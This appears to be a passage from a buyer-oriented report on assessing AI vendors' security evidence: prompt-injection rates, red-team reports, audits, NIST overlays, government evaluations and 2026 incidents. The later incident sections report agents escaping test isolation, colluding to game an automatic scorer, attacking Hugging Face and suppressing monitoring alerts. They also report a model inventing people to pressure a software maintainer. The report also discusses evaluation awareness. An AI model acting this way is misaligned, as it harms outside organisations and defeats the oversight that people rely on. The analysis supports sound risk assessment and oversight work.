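According to developers' own measurements, models have become considerably harder to hijack. Adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card as reported by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

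These are real improvements, but the meaning of a figure such as 0.41% depends on what was counted. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of all attempts succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts at that rate would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is much safer. Anyone who finds such a number in a summary should check the full card to see which share it measures before using it in a risk assessment.

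Attack success rates also vary widely with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat compared two sets of results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

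If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, a breach by the 200th attempt would have been practically certain, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others. The two later percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that the test may have used a small number of scenarios. If so, the benefit of the safeguards could come from a difference of three scenarios, which would be encouraging but far from precise evidence for a buyer.

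TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks through the chat window rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. If the vendor of an email assistant quotes only the chat figure, it omits the more relevant one, because the assistant reads outside content.

Developers' figures are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. One company may count attempts while another counts scenarios. Their attackers have different skills, their agents have different tools, and one may switch on filters that the other leaves off. Anthropic states that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, although it ran some of the tests itself. Even one developer's cards can be hard to compare over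 time. Anthropic measured the improvement of Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new benchmark, so a reader could not simply compare the headline figures in the two cards.

A comparison is fairer when one tester runs the same attacks on all the models with the same tools. The competitions come closer to this but still fall short. For example, OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and Zou and colleagues note that this may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because the participants had had weeks of practice by then. A buyer with two shortlisted products could also commission a small test of both. Even 200 well-chosen attempts on each would reveal a large difference, and the testers could use documents like the buyer's own.

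A model can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. The security vendor Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned almost identical safety scores in its tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1% of the time. An empty response is safe, and perhaps appropriate when the whole input is an attack. But if one sentence planted in a 90-page contract makes the insurer's tool return nothing, an attacker can stop the review of any contract. Testers should therefore also measure how often the product finishes the user's legitimate task, both during attacks and on ordinary documents.

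### What weakens a test as evidence

The vendor usually decides what the testers may attack. It can have good reasons to limit the scope, such as not wanting strangers to disrupt a live service, but it can also leave out the parts it worries about. The contract tool might have a web page for uploads, a plug-in for email and a connection to the insurer's document store. If the testers attacked only the web page, their report may be accurate and still miss the easiest way in. An exclusion is acceptable if the vendor states it and somebody tests the excluded part another way.

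Results go out of date quickly as well. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and announced its successor on November 9 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A vendor that commissioned a red-team exercise on its product in September and switched models in November would have had about ten weeks' use out of the report. (A buyer can make retesting a contractual duty.)

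Changes to filters, instructions or tools can also make a result obsolete. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic specifies which one it used in each test.

Testers also have to determine whether each attack succeeded. They can't read a million attempts, so they commonly use another AI model as the grader. Nasr and colleagues found such graders unreliable, partly because text that works on the model under test can also work on the grader. As with the malware scanners, small error rates matter a lot when successes are rare. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 attacks really work, and that the grader misses one of them and wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. It will report about 14 successes, of which about ten are false. The vendor may then spend weeks working on the false reports and leave the missed attack unfixed.

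In the 2025 competition, AI systems made the initial judgements, and experts from the British and American AI institutes reviewed appeals. Contestants have more reason to appeal when a success is wrongly rejected than when one is wrongly accepted, so the process may have inflated the totals somewhat. With agents, testers can often avoid this problem by checking what happened. For example, they can use a log to see whether a file left the company, without interpreting the model's words. These checks can also have faults, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them.

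A harder problem is that a model may notice it is being tested. Simulated offices tend to look artificial, with a few tidy emails and a colleague with a generic name such as Emma Johnson, and a capable model may recognise the style. If it then acts more carefully than it would in real use, the test will overstate its safety. Developers look for signs of this in the reasoning that models write before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that OpenAI reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it, and that Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has a section on "verbalized grader awareness". But a model could recognise a test without writing about it, so finding few such signs is only mildly reassuring.

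OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publishing it to say that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh those results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The same caution seems right for security tests, although nobody has established how much this awareness changes a model's response to prompt injection. It could make little difference, since a model that misses a planted instruction in ordinary use may also miss it in a test.

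NIST does not yet have a standard way to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In January 2026, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking for public advice on measuring the security of AI agents, with comments due by March 9. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, replied that developing ways to deal with evaluation awareness should be a priority. In the meantime, a vendor can make its tests look more like real work. With the customer's permission, the insurer's vendor could plant harmless test instructions in copies of genuine contracts and run them through the normal product among the day's other documents. This would be harder for a model to recognise as a test than a simulated office.

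### What a usable red-team report contains

Many vendors offer customers a one-page letter stating that a named firm red-teamed the product and found no critical problems. The letter is evidence that a test took place, but the customer can't judge the result from it. For that, the report should include:

- **The product under test.** This means the exact model version, the vendor's instructions to it, the filters, the tools and permissions that the testers had switched on, and the dates.
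- **The attackers' goals and the exclusions.** "Make the tool send a file outside the company" is a goal that a buyer can relate to its own worries. "Test robustness" is not.
- **The attackers themselves.** The report should give their experience, the hours they spent and what they knew about the defences, and say whether they adapted their attacks. It should also name whoever paid them.
- **Counts for each goal and route of attack.** A percentage is of little use without the number of scenarios, the attempts in each, the successes and the unit of counting.
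- **The method of grading.** If an AI model judged the results, a person should have checked a sample of both successes and failures, and the report should give the error rates.
- **Performance on legitimate work.** This includes how often the defences blocked or spoiled harmless documents.
- **Any signs that the model recognised the test**, and how the testers looked for them.
- **Each serious flaw, what the vendor did about it and the result of a retest.**

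A vendor may reasonably refuse to hand over the text of successful attacks because they may also work on other companies' products. The buyer usually needs only a description of each flaw and its consequences. If it needs more, its own security staff could watch a demonstration.

A report with no findings is weak evidence that a system is secure. Skilled attackers have found weaknesses in every leading model they tested in the competitions, so the testers may have had too little time or skill. It is a better sign when a vendor finds flaws and fixes them. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testers had found a new class of prompt-injection attacks on Atlas, its browser agent, and that it had responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025).

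For the insurer, a useful set of results might look like this. Three experienced testers who knew how the filters worked spent ten days on the contract tool, with its email connection switched on. They made 200 attempts in each of 12 scenarios, or 2,400 in all, and nine attempts made the tool send a file outside the company. The overall success rate was about 0.4%, but all nine successes came from the two scenarios involving email attachments, where the rate was 2.25%. At that rate, someone who sent 100 hostile attachments would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one file out.

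The vendor could train the model to resist those attacks and test it again. If it also requires an employee to approve every outgoing file, the insurer no longer depends entirely on the model. The testers should then attack the approval step too, because an employee who sees 60 requests a day may soon approve requests without reading them.

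## What outside auditors and government evaluators confirm

Nobody issues certificates for following the AI development profile (SP 800-218A). As of early December 2026, NIST's AI centre had announced evaluations, agreements with companies and draft guidelines, but no certification scheme. A vendor that calls its AI development "NIST-certified" is therefore wrong, and a buyer should ask what it has instead.

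The outside check is usually a general security audit of the company, though governments also test some models directly. These checks overlap very little, because a company audit may not involve prompting the model at all, and government testers can attack a model without learning who has access to its weights.

### What auditors examine

American buyers probably ask for SOC 2 more often than any other audit. An accounting firm examines a company's controls (its specific safeguards) against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are required, and the company can add others, such as confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on how the controls are designed as of a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is much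 better evidence because a company can satisfy a Type I audit with a control it introduced the week before.

The company writes the description of its system and controls, so it has a lot of influence over what the audit covers. The insurer's vendor might describe its contract tool, database and staff accounts but "carve out" the model developer, so the auditor does not examine the developer's controls. As with the federal attestation form, the insurer would then learn almost nothing about the model and would also need the developer's own SOC 2 report.

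Auditors also work from samples. Suppose the vendor changed staff access rights 400 times in a year and skipped the required approval for 2% of the changes. An auditor who checks 25 of them at random has about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of finding nothing wrong. A clean result is good evidence that the vendor usually follows its rule, but weaker evidence that nobody has unapproved access to the weights.

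ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies and routines a company uses to identify and deal with its security risks. A certification body audits the company, issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a smaller audit. The certificate contains little information, so a buyer should ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls and explains any the company leaves out.

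ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies the same approach to the management of AI. Its controls cover the effects of AI systems on people, the quality and provenance of data, and testing before release. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. An auditor checks that the company has a process for testing its models and follows it, but does not repeat the tests or decide whether an attack success rate is acceptable.

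FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, demands more technical detail. On its traditional route, an independent assessor tests the service against several hundred controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and tries to break in. The provider then reports on vulnerabilities every month and undergoes another assessment every year. In 2025 FedRAMP began a faster route, 20x, which relies on a shorter set of security indicators and on automated checks where possible. That August it started giving priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP has changed the 20x rules in stages, so a buyer should look up a service's current status in the programme's public marketplace. The buyer should also check that the listed product is the one it would be getting, since some companies sell the government a separate edition.

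The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has two levels. At Level 1, the vendor self-attests by publishing its answers to the AI-CAIQ questionnaire. Level 2 adds an outside audit based on ISO/IEC 42001. The Alliance's controls address model security more directly than those of the other schemes, but a buyer should ask whether the auditor examined those controls or only the management system.

| Scheme | Who examines what | Period | Must anyone attack the model? | Nearest NIST tasks |
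|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm tests the controls that the company describes | Usually 3 to 12 months, in the past | No | PO.5.1, PS.1.1, parts of RV |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body audits security management | Three years, with yearly checks | No | PO.5.1, PS.1.1, PW.8 for ordinary code |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body audits AI management | Three years, with yearly checks | No | PW.3.2 and PW.8, as processes |
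| FedRAMP, traditional route | An independent assessor tests a cloud service | Yearly, with monthly reports | No, though testers attack the service around it | PO.5.1, PS.1.1, RV.1, RV.2 |
| STAR for AI | The vendor (Level 1) or an outside auditor (Level 2) | Depends on the level | No | PS.1.3 and PW.3.1, as questions |

The gaps are mostly in the tasks NIST wrote specially for AI. None of the first four schemes specifically requires anyone to search training data for poisoning (PW.3.1), train the model on adversarial samples (PW.3.3) or keep the weights apart from the training data (PS.1.3). The schemes were designed for companies in general, including those with no model weights to protect.

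SOC 2's flexible scope offers a way around this. A developer can write down a control such as "two people must approve every change to production weights", and the auditor will test it with the others. An accounting firm can also add outside criteria to the examination, which is known as SOC 2+. A large customer could ask for the six new AI tasks to go into the next report. The auditor would need staff who understand model training, and the developer would have to make each task specific enough to test.

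### NIST's control overlays

NIST is developing control overlays as a more general solution. Each overlay adapts part of the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system. The catalogue contains over a thousand controls and enhancements worded so that an assessor can check them, whereas the AI development profile describes aims, such as protecting weights. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that whoever writes an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

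NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The developer overlay matters most for evaluating secure development, because NIST intends it to match SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A. NIST describes that mapping as "resources pending".

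NIST has been slow to produce its AI overlays. It first aimed to publish a draft in late 2025. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026 and planned to publish final versions in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated in October and still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. The outline covers predictive AI and uses forecasting machine maintenance and screening job applicants as examples. If a vendor claims in 2026 to meet "the NIST AI overlay," the claim is unfounded because the overlay does not exist yet.

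The outline does suggest what an auditor could do with a finished overlay. For AC-06 (least privilege), one of the sample controls, NIST proposes identifying the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", so an auditor would have to look at automated accounts as well as employees. NIST's method for assessing SP 800-53 controls is to examine records, interview people and test mechanisms. An auditor who applied it to a developer's weights could get a list of every account able to change them, compare it with the approvals, ask the person who grants access how they decide, and then try to change a test copy from an account without permission. For SC-07(10), which covers preventing exfiltration (the removal of data from a network), the auditor could try to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights and see whether anything stopped it.

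Two auditors following the same overlay should reach similar conclusions, which can't be expected if they are only checking whether a company is "aligned with SP 800-218A". But the outline proposes little change to the controls themselves. Of the 11 controls in its sample table, NIST planned to add explanation to all, fill in a blank value for only one (vulnerability scanning) and reword none. The outline also assumes that the organisation already has the SP 800-53 controls for a moderate-impact system. A start-up that applied the overlay alone would have the AI additions without the basic controls they build on, such as access control and logging.

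### What a published government evaluation contains

Government evaluators test the model itself. CAISI, NIST's recently renamed testing centre, makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a publicly downloadable model from a Chinese company.

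CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack agents built on GLM-5.2. In a simulated workspace, it planted instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, the testers selected the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. A program then searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Because this second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

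In tests of its safeguards against misuse, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but none of the ten tasks that required developing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

CAISI provided evidence on hijacking, for which Z.ai had published no results. It also checked some of Z.ai's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software test that CAISI had written, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI did reproduce Z.ai's scores on two public tests of science and mathematics.

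Buyers of a product built on GLM-5.2 need to check how the vendor runs the model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The evaluation is a fair starting point if the vendor also runs the original weights itself, although whoever hosts an open model can remove its safeguards. The tests don't show how Z.ai screened its training data or who could alter the weights. The assessment therefore provides evidence about what the PW.8 tasks cover, but almost none about the PO and PS tasks.

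An earlier evaluation suggests how much such tests can help a buyer choose between models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. When tested with a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

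But buyers can't get a report like this for most models. The recent model evaluations NIST has announced are mainly of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with American models included for comparison. The choice is partly political. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The favourable hijacking result for GLM-5.2 is some reassurance that the testers still report what they find.

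CAISI also tests American models before release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier partnerships. The government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Federal buyers may learn more, because CAISI has agreed to support the General Services Administration with evaluations at the time of purchase. NIST has also opened a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as grading performance in selected areas, which is different from evaluating security.

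### Executive Order 14409 and results that buyers cannot see

President Trump extended government testing with Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies have the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

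The Congressional Research Service says coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration has used compulsion elsewhere, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A buyer that depends on one leading model might therefore want to have a substitute ready.

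The administration finalised the tests by early August, but a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). More than a month later, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of how little they had revealed about the tests.

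A commercial buyer can learn very little from this process, even when a developer advertises that the government tested its model before release. If the result is classified, a developer that knows it cannot share it with ordinary customers. Taking part is informative only if secure developers are more likely to do so than insecure ones. If nine in ten developers of each kind take part, a buyer who thought good and poor security equally likely should still think so after learning that a particular developer took part.

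The label "covered frontier model" refers to what a model can do to other people's computers, which makes it even easier to misread. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. A high score means the model is good at breaking into networks. It is not evidence that the developer protects the model's weights, or that the model will ignore an instruction hidden in a draft contract. So even a buyer with a security clearance would have to ask the vendor for its hijacking tests.

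There are reasonable grounds for secrecy. A public account of how a model attacks a hospital's network could help criminals, and developers can train on published tests. Taylor, who set up NIST's AI centre and now runs an AI company, argues instead for public safety benchmarks that outsiders can interpret in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 suggests a workable compromise. CAISI kept its hijacking scenarios private but published the method, results and limitations, which gives buyers enough information without helping attackers much.

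The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a separate objection, that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, and leaving the final decision to the agencies. This would make the classified results more reliable but take somewhat longer, and buyers still would not see the results.

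### Are certified firms more secure?

An audit is worth paying for only if companies that pass are harder to attack, or at least if weak companies tend to fail. There is little direct evidence that either is true. No published study appears to compare breach rates at AI companies with and without SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for anyone to have tried.

The most encouraging figures come from simpler schemes. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers only five areas, such as firewalls and prompt updates, which an assessor can check quite directly. HITRUST, which certifies mainly healthcare companies, reported that 0.59% of its certified environments had a breach in 2024, but it sells the certificates and has no matched group of uncertified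 companies for comparison.

Both figures may overstate the effect of certification, because companies that seek a certificate may already care more about security than others do and might have had fewer breaches without it. This matters less to a buyer than to a regulator, because a certificate that only identifies careful companies is still useful to a buyer.

Certification can also attract less trustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then a leading issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's standards were too loose to keep them out. A privacy seal is much easier to get than a serious Type II report, so the result doesn't apply directly to those reports,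 but it shows why the examiner's strictness matters more than the name on the certificate.

### Unreliable audits

An honest audit can miss severe problems. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, had passed outside audits of its management system, which appeared to be in order. In 2011, a hacker broke in and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. The security firm Fox-IT then found weak passwords and critical servers without antivirus protection. DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

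The allegations about Delve, a start-up that sells audit-preparation software, are more serious because they concern fabrication. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of producing fake evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and sending customers to firms that approved the reports without real examination. The material came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor. Customers had paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages covering both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001.

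Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Several customers still announced that they were moving to rival services. Oliver had not verified the allegations when writing *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* but found them specific enough to take seriously.

Delve's explanation could account for some of the evidence, because companies with similar cloud systems operate similar controls and auditors reuse wording for them. But a template can't explain a test result that someone wrote before the auditor did the test. Whether that happened is the central factual question, and a buyer can't settle it by reading a finished report, because a genuine report and an invented one may look the same.

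The allegations against Delve point to incentives that are common in SOC 2 audits, though they don't show that most SOC 2 reports are false. The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and its customers often check only that a report exists. Clarence Chio, whose company sells tools for assessing vendors, argues more broadly in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that a report can differ widely from what happens inside a vendor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

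Checking the auditor is easier than repeating the audit. American state boards keep registers of licensed accounting firms, and other accountants periodically review the work of firms that issue SOC 2 reports. For ISO certificates, the certification body should have accreditation from a recognised national organisation, and the international database IAF CertSearch lists many valid certificates. The insurer can also contact the auditor to confirm that it issued the document, using contact details from the register and not from the report.

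Next the insurer should read the auditor's tests, which many buyers skip. It could choose one important control, such as the approval of access to customers' contracts, and ask the vendor for the records the auditor sampled. As with questionnaires, a few exceptions, each with a sensible explanation, are often more convincing than a spotless report. If the description mentions an office or a database the vendor has never had, somebody probably copied it from another company's report.

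## What incidents and patch records reveal

Suppliers prepare their questionnaires, system cards and audits partly to impress customers. Incidents are unplanned, so how a company handles one is better evidence of how its security works day to day, including whether anyone acts on alerts. In 2026, leading AI developers published unusually detailed accounts of what had gone wrong in their tests. They are mostly self-reported, but they include dates and decisions that a buyer can compare with NIST's tasks.

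### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. The models, running as agents on isolated computers, got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran code on 41 of the site's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

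The closest NIST task is PO.5.1, which covers separating and protecting environments. OpenAI had separated its environments and could truthfully have told a customer so. But the isolated computers, many of them using the same credentials, could all reach one internal server that supplied software packages. That server could reach the internet and had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and monitoring credentials.

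PO.5.3, on continuous monitoring, is more revealing here, because OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem well before the alert that led them to stop the tests.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
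| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over the package server | They rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | They began stopping the evaluation the same day |

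The monitoring tools worked on June 27 and July 5, but people mishandled the alerts. In June, OpenAI could have truthfully answered "yes" on a questionnaire about whether it monitored its development environments. A buyer would learn more by asking who has the authority to stop a test and what would make them do so.

OpenAI also had a more specialised monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but it covered most internal coding work and not these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used hindsight from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate is a weaker guide to how well the monitor would catch a different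 incident.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the delay at a week. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public the next. Hugging Face also needed to fix its alerting. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes new alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

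OpenAI has since restricted internet access from its research systems and strengthened their isolation. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule directly addresses the mistake of June 27, and a customer could ask how often responders have used it. Other repairs are less complete. The technical report's "Changes made" section includes a tool for halting evaluations, but OpenAI still "is developing" it, so a customer should also ask for completion dates.

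Two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, investigated part of the incident without payment. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. Customers therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did, but depend on OpenAI's account of whether the repairs work. (OpenAI says that the security company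 CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.)

The incident is poor evidence that a customer's own assistant would attack anyone. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, giving the models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The incident is better evidence about OpenAI's internal security, because the agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A large customer should ask whether anyone with that access could have read or changed the weights of a released model.

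### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and asks the court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

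OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply doesn't settle much, because one company can handle a common problem worse than the others. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

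The complaint's most useful allegation for buyers, Xinhua reports, is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. If so, a buyer relying on public information would have known of about a third of them. The definition of losing control could explain some of the gap, since it might cover both an agent that opens one forbidden web page and a group of agents that attacks another company. A buyer that asks a developer for its total should therefore also ask what the developer counts as a loss of control.

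Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This would cast doubt on the repairs if it happened under the controls that OpenAI introduced after July, but it would suggest that those controls work if it happened earlier and they revealed it.

### A Claude model in a British government test

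The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, also had an incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

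AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The activity began on July 25, but AISI noticed it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour. Separated environments (PO.5.1) and monitoring (PO.5.3) are again the relevant tasks, but this time the failures were the evaluator's, so the incident provides no evidence about Anthropic's own networks. It does bear on Anthropic's testing (PW.8.2), and a customer could ask whether the company had seen this tendency in Mythos 5 before release.

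AISI responded with tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block actions during a test. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves (AISI (2026)). Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Keeping a model away from AISI reduces the chance of another accident there, but it removes one of the few outside checks a buyer might have relied on.

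AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. In AISI's simulated repeats of the exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other developers' models, so switching suppliers might not avoid the problem.

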